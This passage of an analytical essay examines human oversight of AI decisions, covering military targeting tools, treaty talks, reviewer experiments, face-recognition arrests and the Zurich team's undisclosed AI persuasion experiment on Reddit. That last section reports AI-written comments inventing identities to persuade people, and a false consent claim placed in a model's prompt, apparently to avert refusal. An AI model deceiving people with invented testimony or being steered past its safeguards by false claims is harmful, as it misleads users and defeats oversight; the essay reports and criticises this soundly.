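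Critics can accept most of this and still object to how armies tend to use the time they save. Suppose a team has 200 working hours in a day, and each target takes four hours to prepare and one to check. The team can handle 40 targets a day. New software then cuts the preparation to five minutes.

| | Old method | Software, same number of targets | Software, many more targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets per day | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
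| Preparation per target | 4 hours | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Checking per target | 1 hour | 4 hours 55 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Wrong targets before checking, if 2% are wrong | about 1 | about 1 | 20 |

The software makes the second column possible, which would be a real improvement on the first. But a commander who wants to overwhelm an enemy in the first days of a war will prefer the third column, which has 25 times as many mistakes to catch and a fraction of the time to catch them. Wood and Rebera describe human judgement as a finite resource, and a thousand decisions a day would quickly exhaust it.

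The argument from urgency is also much weaker for buildings than for mobile launchers. The Minab site had been in the database for years and could not move. A program that checked old records against new images would have helped there, but one that only produced target lists faster would not. A single product could in principle do both.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and many governments want to keep the use of force under "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British disarmament organisation, introduced the phrase in 2013.

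*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper by Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, proposes conditions for meaningful human control of weapons. The technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent. Users need accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the technology and the place where they will use it. People must be able to exercise judgement and intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

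Most of this matches the authority, information, competence and time that a reviewer needs in a welfare office or an insurance company. The emphasis on predictability is new. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may have no chance to intervene later, so they have to judge the attack in advance, which requires knowing roughly what the weapon will do.

In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven argued that humans have meaningful control of a system if it responds to the relevant human reasons and facts, and if its actions can be traced to at least one person who understands the system and their own moral responsibility for its effects. An army could meet both conditions without a person approving every shot. By the officials' account, the process in Minab failed the first, because it did not respond to the fact that the building was a school.

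Wood and Rebera put more weight on training. A system may correctly identify an enemy fighter as a lawful target and still miss a good reason not to attack, and they argue that people with experience and good character can notice such reasons in ways no rule book captures. Their argument is plausible for a soldier who can see the person, but such judgement helps less when an officer has only a label on a screen, because even someone with excellent judgement needs accurate facts.

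The United States prefers to speak of human judgement rather than control. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for the treaty talks in Geneva, the US government argued that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. A ship's missile defence, for example, would fail to protect the ship if it waited for a person to approve each shot. The government also objected that a focus on "control" could obscure the real aim of making weapons do what commanders intend.

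The American wording is more flexible, but it lets the military decide what is appropriate, and a commander could call almost any amount of review appropriate. "Meaningful" is also vague, but Roff and Moyes's conditions at least give outsiders something to check. If the officers' account is right, a 20-second review of a name on Lavender's list does not meet those conditions, because the reviewer lacks both the information and the time to reach a different result.

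Both phrases come from the debate over autonomous weapons, and the directive governs weapon systems. According to their users, Lavender and Maven only recommend targets. An army could therefore comply with strict rules on autonomous weapons and still approve targets from a list in seconds.

### The treaty talks after the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. At the review conference that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, they did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

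Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for binding rules on autonomous weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons.

Russia's argument is partly right. The law of war already requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take feasible precautions to verify their targets. But it does not specify how long a reviewer must spend, what information the reviewer needs or how predictable a weapon must be. Supporters of a treaty want rules on these points.

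*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 became weaker over the week. It first became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone seemed to understand, and then an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At around two o'clock on the last morning, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

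Under the final text, a group of government experts is instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The states will decide whether the instrument is binding only after it is drafted. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had set out proposals for a binding instrument in August (ICRC, 2026), regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

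The Swiss view has some merit because the experts now have a text to write and a deadline. But the countries that prevented negotiations in November can also block a binding text in 2028, and nothing in the mandate gives them a reason to change their minds.

Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Some states did this for cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. After CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006, a group led by Norway started separate talks and adopted a ban within two years. More than 100 countries have joined it, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not.

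## Experiments on whether human reviewers catch AI errors

Most of the safeguards in these cases depend on a person noticing that the software is wrong. Courts usually have to work out from emails and testimony whether anyone could have noticed. In an experiment, the researcher knows which advice is bad and can count how often people follow it. The results give little reason to expect that adding a reviewer will reliably reduce errors, though they don't show that people blindly obey machines.

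### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches 30 percent of the errors, which removes 15 and leaves 35. But the reviewer also overturns 3 percent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 29 new errors. The number of errors rises from 50 to about 64.

Review lowers the total only if the reviewer spoils fewer than 15 correct results, or about 1.6 percent of them. In general, if the software is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, the reviewer must overturn less than *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*) of the correct results. This limit shrinks quickly as the software improves:

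| Errors by the AI, per 1,000 cases | Errors after review | Highest share of correct results the reviewer can overturn without adding errors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 164 | 7.5% |
| 50 | 64 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 37 | 0.3% |

In every row, the reviewer catches 30 percent of errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of correct results. This reviewer reduces the number of errors when the software is poor but nearly quadruples it when the software is very good.

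Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, but they rarely are. If the 50 original errors were wrongful refusals of rent support and the 29 new ones were payments to people who didn't qualify, a city could reasonably prefer the 64 errors left after review, because fifteen families would keep their homes and the city would only waste some money. If the reviewer instead mostly turned correct approvals into refusals, the review would increase both the number of errors and the harm they caused.

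### Experiments with civil servants, recruiters and cadets

In three experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants gave the algorithm's advice no more weight than the expert's in both the first experiment, with 605 people, and the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and the source of the advice again made no significant difference.

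The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants. They too showed no special deference to the algorithm, and the ethnic pattern did not appear. The researchers ran the experiment soon after the childcare benefits scandal and suggested that officials had become more alert to discrimination. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results, and nobody knows how long such alertness lasts.

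The officials in these experiments could see evidence that contradicted the algorithm's advice. A Dutch official checking a childcare file in 2015 was not given the reasons for its score, so could not check them against anything. The lack of automation bias in the experiments is therefore weak evidence about whether officials in that office deferred to the scores.

In the summer of 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany would correct a discriminatory system. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The "applicants" were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and, in a separate task, received a loan and chosen how much to pay back.

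Each professional chose between the two applicants in 12 successive pairs, knowing each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The payment depended on how well one of the chosen applicants had done. A third of the professionals worked alone, a third got advice from a "generic" model that used gender and nationality, and a third got advice from a "fair" model that did not. The researchers told those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

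Despite the warning, participants followed the generic model no less than the others followed the fair one. Professionals working alone had slightly favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair model, and those using the generic model, which strongly favoured men, discriminated against women. The generic model also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

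The participants barely followed the advice. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they picked that person only about 55 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either model's recommendations. Their reluctance didn't protect the applicants, because a small influence in the same direction across thousands of decisions was enough to reverse the gender bias.

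EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary of the project, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. That seems right for this setting, but the reviewers' task was hard because the researchers had deliberately given them the same facts as the generic model, leaving them no additional information to correct it with.

In a more recent American experiment, people followed biased advice much more closely. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that University of Washington researchers asked participants to choose three of five job candidates, four of whom were equally qualified. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. The 528 participants first chose without advice and then with recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, which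 they based on their own tests of three common systems.

Without advice, or with neutral advice, participants picked the groups at equal rates. When the recommender was biased towards one group, they picked that group up to 90 percent of the time. This may be partly because the candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no reason to reject the recommendation and used it as a tie-breaker. Real shortlists contain many near-ties, and a reviewer who looks at only one of them sees nothing wrong. The bias shows only when someone counts the choices across many shortlists.

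*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and the cadets in 3.9 percent. Both groups more often made the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice. This combination makes the total rise in the example of the 1,000 cases.

The cadets' lower rate is encouraging, but they differ from the public in age, selection and much else, so it isn't clear that military training was the cause. The experiment also covered only people who act on wrong advice, not those who fail to act because the software raised no alarm, as when some Central Command staff apparently expected Maven to flag outdated records before the Minab strike.

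### Whether people and AI do better together

Results from single experiments depend heavily on the task, so it helps to pool them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the AI systems tested were simple by today's standards, but a 2026 analysis of newer systems found the same overall pattern.

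People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely performance varies. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the better of the human or the AI working alone. The human made the final decision in more than 95 percent of the combinations, much like the usual human in the loop.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show what made the difference:

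| Share of correct answers | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks. People who knew birds could tell when to trust it, and together they were more accurate than either alone. People who were hardly better than chance at spotting fake reviews couldn't tell when the AI was wrong, and they rejected some of its correct answers. The same pattern held across the 106 experiments, where the combination gained 0.46 over the human when the human was better alone, and lost 0.54 compared with the AI when the AI was better alone.

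Reviewers are therefore most useful for checking software that performs worse than they do, which is the software there is least reason to deploy. They also need to know which of the software's answers to doubt, and someone can be good at the task itself without having that skill.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise in October for generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. AI agents found and read the studies, and the three researchers checked samples of the agents' work. The analysis covers 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, so the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. But people with AI again did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 standard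 deviations.

The second figure is less certain than the first because only 171 of the effects came with a measurement of the AI alone. Part of the loss may also be a statistical artefact, because the comparison always uses the better of two measured results, which is sometimes better only by luck. This makes the benchmark slightly too high. In many of the experiments, people also used a chatbot to improve their own work rather than to approve or reject a decision that software had already made. Still, two nearly separate sets of studies with different technologies support the same conclusion.

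The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models in it are older than those now in use. Better models probably won't make human review easier, because they will make more tasks resemble the hotel reviews, where people lack the skill to tell the AI's rare mistakes from its correct answers.

Combinations of humans and AI did better when each handled different parts of the task, which suggests a use for people other than reviewing the AI's answers. The 2024 analysis had found only three experiments of this kind, too few to draw a conclusion. Vaccaro and her co-authors warn that even the new result is a correlation. But it fits the cases in which a human contribution clearly helped. A caseworker who phones a former employer, or asks a driver about a long detour, obtains information the software lacked, which adds much more than just approving or rejecting its answer.

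### What changes a reviewer's performance

Time and workload limit how well reviewers can check AI output. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers are often on a tight schedule with many cases to review (Hindi, 2025, in *Green*). Tedium probably makes this worse. If the software is wrong once in 20 cases, a reviewer approves 19 correct results for every error and rarely learns which result was wrong.

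Even experts with authority look for shortcuts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them at one large technology company, who supervise AI agents that write code. The developers found the agents' code difficult to review and often worked under time pressure. Some treated passing the automatic tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, although tests catch only the faults their writers anticipated. The developers also did much of their supervising before the agent wrote any code, by restricting what it could do and planning the work with it. A benefits office could similarly decide in advance which kinds of claim the software may not handle.

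Independent information gives the reviewer grounds to disagree. The Dutch participants had evidence that contradicted the prediction and were willing to use it.

Paying the recruiters and bankers for good choices did not teach them when to rely on the AI. They were not told during the task which of their choices had turned out well. In interviews afterwards, participants asked for feedback and for clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. They saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. A bonus for accuracy would probably achieve little in an organisation whose managers reward agreement with the software, as the plaintiffs allege naviHealth's managers did with a 1 percent target.

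It is easy to change the order in which a reviewer sees the file and the AI's advice. Reviewers who must record a judgement before the advice appears have to look at the file first, and any later change of mind leaves a record. Green discusses this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) as one way to reduce undue reliance, though he doubts that such measures go far enough. It also takes longer, because the reviewer has to do the whole job rather than just check the answer, and this removes much of the saving for which the deployer bought the software.

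Explanations are the remedy people most often suggest, but the evidence on them is mixed. Green cites research in which explanations made people trust wrong advice more. The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference on average, while the new one found that people with AI improved more when it provided explanations.

These findings can all be true at once. Suppose an AI answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. People accept 80 percent of its answers without explanations and 90 percent with them, and in both cases they accept right and wrong answers at the same rate. Explanations then raise the number of correct decisions from 740 to 820, so an experiment would show that they help. However, the number of AI errors that people catch falls from 20 to 10. An organisation that wants better average results might be pleased, but the explanations would have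 failed if they were meant to help people catch mistakes.

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it looks worse when the answer is wrong. "Refused because of a correction three years ago" meets this condition because the reviewer can look up the correction and see whose mistake it was. A fluent paragraph from a language model may read equally well whether the answer is right or wrong, as ChatGPT's "DEI Rationale" often did.

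### Wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches

Many police forces have tried to solve this problem by telling officers that a face-recognition match is only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. The software compares a picture of a suspect with a database of photographs and returns the most similar faces. Officers then have to find other evidence, so these cases are a rough field test of human review.

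In January 2020, Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in front of his family for stealing watches from a shop. Software had matched a blurry still from the shop's camera with his driving licence photo. The report on the match was marked in capital letters as an investigative lead, not probable cause for an arrest. Detectives put his photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had only seen the theft on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

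The officers had formally followed the rule by obtaining a second piece of evidence, but it was not independent of the first. The software picks out people who look like the suspect, and a witness who then sees one of them in a line-up is likely to notice the same resemblance. In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a match and a line-up of this kind. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, the police may no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

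Nobody has a full count of the searches, the arrests that followed or the innocent people arrested, so the known wrongful arrests can't show how often the rule fails. Live trials by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019, which Green also discusses, provide a better measure. University of Essex researchers observed six of the trials. Cameras scanned people in the street, and officers judged whether each match was credible before anyone stopped the person.

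The researchers could analyse 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 and accepted 26, but four of the people in the accepted matches disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people the police stopped and identified, 14 (nearly two thirds) were the wrong person. The officers' review helped somewhat, since at least some of the 16 rejected matches were surely mistakes, but they still accepted far too many wrong matches.

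Face recognition has become much more accurate since the London software and the Detroit match, but the lesson about evidence still largely applies. The larger the database, the more closely an innocent stranger can resemble the suspect, and the more convincing the mistake will look to a human. Checking a match properly requires evidence unrelated to appearance, such as a phone's location or a receipt.

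### Green's case against oversight policies

Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, the policies therefore create a false sense of security. Faulty or controversial tools look acceptable because a human is supposed to catch the errors, so nobody has to ask whether the agency should use the tools at all.

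In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a score calculated by a secret method, partly because they remained free to disregard it. The court thus relied on judges' discretion to address doubts about the tool, though judges had no means of checking the score.

Green also argues that these policies let the vendor and the agency blame errors on the person who was supposed to catch them. That person is often the most junior one involved and had no say in the choice of tool, the threshold or the number of cases per day. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, go further and argue that overseers without adequate training, competence or authority could be worse than none, because they give decisions false legitimacy.

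Green proposes instead that an agency be required to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight it proposes. The public could then examine this case and approve or reject it before the agency adopts the tool. Under such a rule, Detroit's police would have had to produce figures on how well officers tell good matches from bad, and London's figures would have weakened their case.

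This critique is strong against policies that only mention a human reviewer, but weaker as a general verdict on human review, because performance varies so much between settings. The bird-watchers improved on the AI by a wide margin. A welfare office might do far better than the offices in these cases if it gave its reviewers the full file, an hour per case and the habit of deciding before they see the AI's answer, and it could test whether it did. Green's proposal would allow this, since an agency with good evidence that review works could keep its reviewers. Much of the disagreement is over who has to produce that evidence. It seems fair to ask this of the deployer, who chose the tool and has the records.

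Another reply is that there are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the EU's AI Act, counts accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. Someone who loses a home or a job may reasonably want a person to have considered the case and to answer for the result, even if a machine would have made the same decision. A person can also hear facts that aren't in any database, such as that the city itself caused the correction in the applicant's file.

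Experiments miss almost all of this benefit, because their participants review a fixed set of facts and never talk to the person concerned. But the benefit depends on contact, so a physician who reads files in another state and an analyst who approves a name on a target list offer neither empathy nor a hearing. The reply is therefore a better argument for having someone who hears appeals and has the power to grant them than for having someone check every case without talking to the person concerned.

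### The case for leaving the decision to the software

If people using AI do worse than the AI alone, one could also remove the people. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, notes that algorithms seem to make better decisions than humans in some areas, such as bail and medical diagnosis. For bail, he cites Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, who calculated from New York City cases that a model could have cut crime by released defendants by up to a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed up to about 40 percent fewer people without increasing crime.

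Those figures come from a simulation, because nobody knows what the defendants whom judges jailed would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from similar defendants. Judges may also care about things that were not in the model, such as whether a defendant would lose custody of a child. Even so, a benefit half as large would spare thousands of people jail, and anyone who insists on unaided human decisions has to accept that those people would be jailed.

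Caputo adds that algorithms are often easier to correct than people. A programmer can fix a fault in a formula for every future case, whereas a judge's prejudice may persist despite any amount of training. This advantage depends on someone finding the fault and wanting to fix it. Robodebt's formula, for example, would have been easy to correct in 2015 but ran for four more years.

The experiments therefore support full automation where the software is demonstrably more accurate than the people it replaces, the stakes are modest, and a wronged person can quickly reach someone who can change the result. Poor performance by reviewers in nursing care or benefits doesn't by itself justify full automation there, because the software may also be inaccurate, as it was in Robodebt and the first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check.

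### How to test a review process

The simplest measure is the override rate, the share of results that reviewers change. It is hard to interpret on its own because reviewers with the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors. The reviewer in the first example overturned about 44 of 1,000 results and left 64 errors. A reviewer with the same override rate would leave about 90 errors by overturning results at random, or 6 by overturning only wrong ones.

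A reviewer who spends one second on a case, as Cigna's doctors allegedly did, hasn't reviewed it. A longer time doesn't prove that a review happened, because the reviewer can leave the case open on a screen while doing something else.

Deployers can directly measure how often reviewers catch AI errors by planting some. Managers insert cases to which they know the right answer, attach deliberately wrong recommendations, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test their staff this way, with software that adds fictitious weapons to X-ray images of real bags. In a benefits office, the planted cases should be copies of closed files under invented names, so that no real applicant is refused because of the test.

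The test also has to include many more correct recommendations than planted errors. With 100 planted errors, a manager can estimate the share that reviewers catch to within about nine percentage points, which is enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. The rate at which reviewers overturn correct recommendations has to be measured more precisely, because the difference between 1.6 and 3 percent matters to how much harm they do. Measuring a 3 percent rate to within one point takes about 1,000 correct recommendations.

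Some decisions have no known right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) raises this problem for hiring, where a reviewer and the software's provider may disagree about what a fair outcome is. This makes it hard to show that the software improperly influenced a reviewer, and the article concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable proof of automation bias.

That may be true of a single decision in court, but an organisation can learn more by comparing many decisions. It can send a random sample of files to a second group of reviewers who don't see the software's output. If the second group reaches the software's result in 80 percent of cases and the ordinary reviewers in 97 percent, the output is influencing the ordinary reviewers. Managers would still have to look at the files on which the groups differ to find out whether the influence is good.

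Participants and experts in the study by Gaudeul and colleagues suggested checking overrides too, since reviewers can use them to favour people like themselves. The research team also recommended regularly monitoring final outcomes for bias, which would catch the pattern in the recruitment experiments that could not be seen in any single decision. These checks require a deployer to keep the software's recommendation, the reviewer's decision, the time spent and the eventual outcome for every case, and to let someone outside the office examine the records, but they do not require new technology.

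## The undisclosed AI experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used accounts posing as ordinary members to post AI-written arguments on r/changemyview, a debating forum on Reddit. They wanted to find out how well a language model can change people's minds when nobody suspects that one is being used. The forum's members did not know they were test subjects, as participants in AI experiments normally do.

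### How the experiment worked

On r/changemyview, which has almost four million members, someone states an opinion and invites others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing enough to reconsider awards it a "delta". The researchers described their method in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), which they released without their names. Software selected new posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each one to one of three methods:

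- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received a guess at the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views.
- **Community-aligned:** the researchers used a model they had trained on earlier comments that had won deltas.

To make the guess, another model read up to 100 of the poster's earlier posts and comments. Its instructions stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, but nobody had asked them. The researchers presumably added this claim to keep the model from refusing.

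For each post, the software wrote 16 replies and a model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the account posted the winner after a delay, usually about 15 minutes, so that the reply didn't look automatic.

The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. Reddit later let the forum's moderators release an archive, which Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed in *How Far Did They Go?* The archive holds 1,532 comments from 33 of the 34 accounts.

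Many of the comments included invented personal details. One account wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, and another argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement. A third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have seen the effects of a "men vs women" narrative there, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments claimed some identity. They counted these with a language model and included any claim to a job or an experience, so most of these comments were probably less shocking than the examples in the news.

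The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them on 17 March 2025, after it had ended. The moderators told the members on 26 April.

### What the deltas measured

The draft reports how often each kind of comment won a delta. The last column shows the plausible range for each rate, given the number of comments.

| Type of comment | Won a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
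| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned AI | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers concluded from these figures that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The human rate is an average that includes careless comments, but the personalised comments also did better than about 98 percent of the forum's most successful debaters. Profiling the posters was the most intrusive part of the experiment, but it had no clear benefit even for the researchers, since the generic comments did almost as well.

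The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analyzed only the 478 that were not later deleted. This could have inflated the result if annoyed or unconvinced posters were more likely to delete their posts. If the three groups were of equal size, the remaining comments received about 70 deltas. Even if the deleted posts had produced none, the rate would be 6.6 percent (70 out of 1,061), still more than twice the human rate. The Decoder's totals of 137 deltas and 1,783 comments give a similar rate of 7.7 percent.

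A more serious problem is that the AI could lie. It could pose as a shelter worker in one discussion and a rape survivor in the next, which an honest person can't do, so the comparison doesn't separate skill at arguing from freedom to invent evidence. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, an article from the University of Melbourne, adds that the study had no controls for bots and trolls, so some of the accounts the AI persuaded may also have been run by software. Posters can also easily award a delta out of politeness, and nobody checked whether they still held their new view a week later. The draft is decent evidence that undisclosed AI can win deltas on this forum, but weak evidence that it lastingly changes minds.

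The draft also states that no member suggested that AI had written the comments. Reddit's spam filters, however, eventually hid 21 of the 34 accounts from other users, according to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*.

### The dispute over consent

The researchers admitted that they had broken the forum's rule against AI-generated comments. They argued that the subject was important enough to justify this, that disclosure would have made the study impossible, and that members had asked for arguments against their views. They later offered a "full and deeply felt apology".

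The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation". They did not object to research in general. They had helped more than a dozen academic teams and had no complaint about a test in which OpenAI used a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

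Research ethics allows some studies without prior consent. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst says that such a study must carry only the risks of daily life, that no other method may be able to answer the question, and that the knowledge must be worth it. The researchers must also inform participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research in a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for the community, and Hurst thinks the moderators' permission was needed in this case.

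The Zurich team's strongest argument was that its experiment required secrecy. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports experiments in which participants consented, knew they were talking to an AI and received corrections afterwards. Such experiments can show that AI persuades people, but not how persuasive undisclosed AI accounts are on a real forum.

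The researchers could have asked for consent without revealing which accounts were theirs. Members could have agreed that some replies over the next few months might come from AI, much as patients in a drug trial agree that they may get a placebo. This would have made people more suspicious and perhaps lowered the persuasion rates. The moderators might have refused, but expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask. Hurst thought that having an AI pose as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category.

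Informing people afterwards is also harder online than in a laboratory. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) describes another Reddit study without informed consent, in which automated accounts gave users awards. The researchers plan to disclose it in a single public post because they think users who got a private message would not remember the interaction. A public post is reasonable for an award but would be inadequate for someone who had discussed sexual violence with an invented survivor.

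### How the university and Reddit responded

An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the plan in April 2024 and called it "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow this advice, which was not binding. Pursuit adds that the committee had approved arguments based on values, and that the researchers never sought approval for personalised ones.

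The moderators complained and asked the university to block publication. The university formally warned the principal investigator, but replied that it could not stop the paper and that suppressing it would be disproportionate because the risks were minimal. After the public reaction, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee announced stricter reviews and consultation with online communities.

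The university also told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers were responsible (*How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*). The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. It was therefore unclear who was accountable to the members for the experiment.

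Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts, announced formal legal demands and improved its detection tools.

### How this harm differs from a wrong decision

Nobody lost a benefit, a job or medical care, and the comments may have contained good arguments. One reader of Retraction Watch asked why it should matter who wrote the comments, since their effect comes from the words and everybody on the forum uses a pseudonym.

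This objection works for some comments. If an account argues that higher pay for physics teachers would cause resentment among their colleagues, a reader can judge the argument without knowing where it came from. But "I work at a shelter and have seen this" is testimony, which is evidence only if somebody saw it. Jaidka and Ahmed found claims to personal experience in 65 percent of the comments. The members could not weigh these claims properly because they did not know the experiences were invented.

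The forum's users also could not choose whether to debate an AI or whether to be research subjects. Some would happily debate a machine, but others come to the forum to meet people who disagree with them, and might not spend an evening writing replies to software. Someone willing to hear an argument from an AI might still refuse to let researchers use their old posts to guess their ethnicity and politics.

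An appeal can't repair this harm as it can a wrongful refusal, because there is no decision to reverse. The harm also reaches members who never received an AI comment. Sarah Gilbert, who studies online communities at Cornell University, asked whether people would still trust that they weren't talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose without that trust.

### Why people who use AI keep quiet about it

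The researchers hid the AI to protect their experiment, but ordinary users have a reason to hide it too. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann report 13 experiments in which participants judged people and organisations, such as professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, that did or did not disclose using AI for their work. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it, apparently because they saw the use of AI as less legitimate. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, though it fell less among participants who liked technology. But participants had even less trust in those whose use of AI was exposed by someone else.

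Whether a writer keeps more trust by hiding AI use therefore depends on the risk of getting caught. Suppose disclosure lowers trust in the writer by 10 points and exposure lowers it by 20. A writer who cares only about trust does better by saying nothing as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. On r/changemyview, where no member voiced a suspicion in four months, that chance would have looked very small.

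The penalty may not apply to every kind of AI use. In *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Walsh (2025) describes Stanford research on political messages and notes that people may find an argument more credible from an AI than from a human opponent. The two findings are compatible, because a professor who uses AI to grade is delegating work that students expect a person to do, while an openly artificial debater is not presented as a person. The Zurich researchers, however, could not have disclosed the AI and kept the accounts' invented life stories.

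Rules that rely on voluntary disclosure therefore penalise only honest people. A mandatory rule at least applies to everyone, but r/changemyview already had one, and it failed because the moderators could not tell who was breaking it. To change the calculation above, a rule needs a realistic chance of detection and a penalty that outweighs the trust people keep by not disclosing.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

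The EU's AI Act makes some disclosure mandatory. Article 50 divides the duties between providers, who develop an AI system or have it developed and offer or use it under their own name, and deployers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain them:

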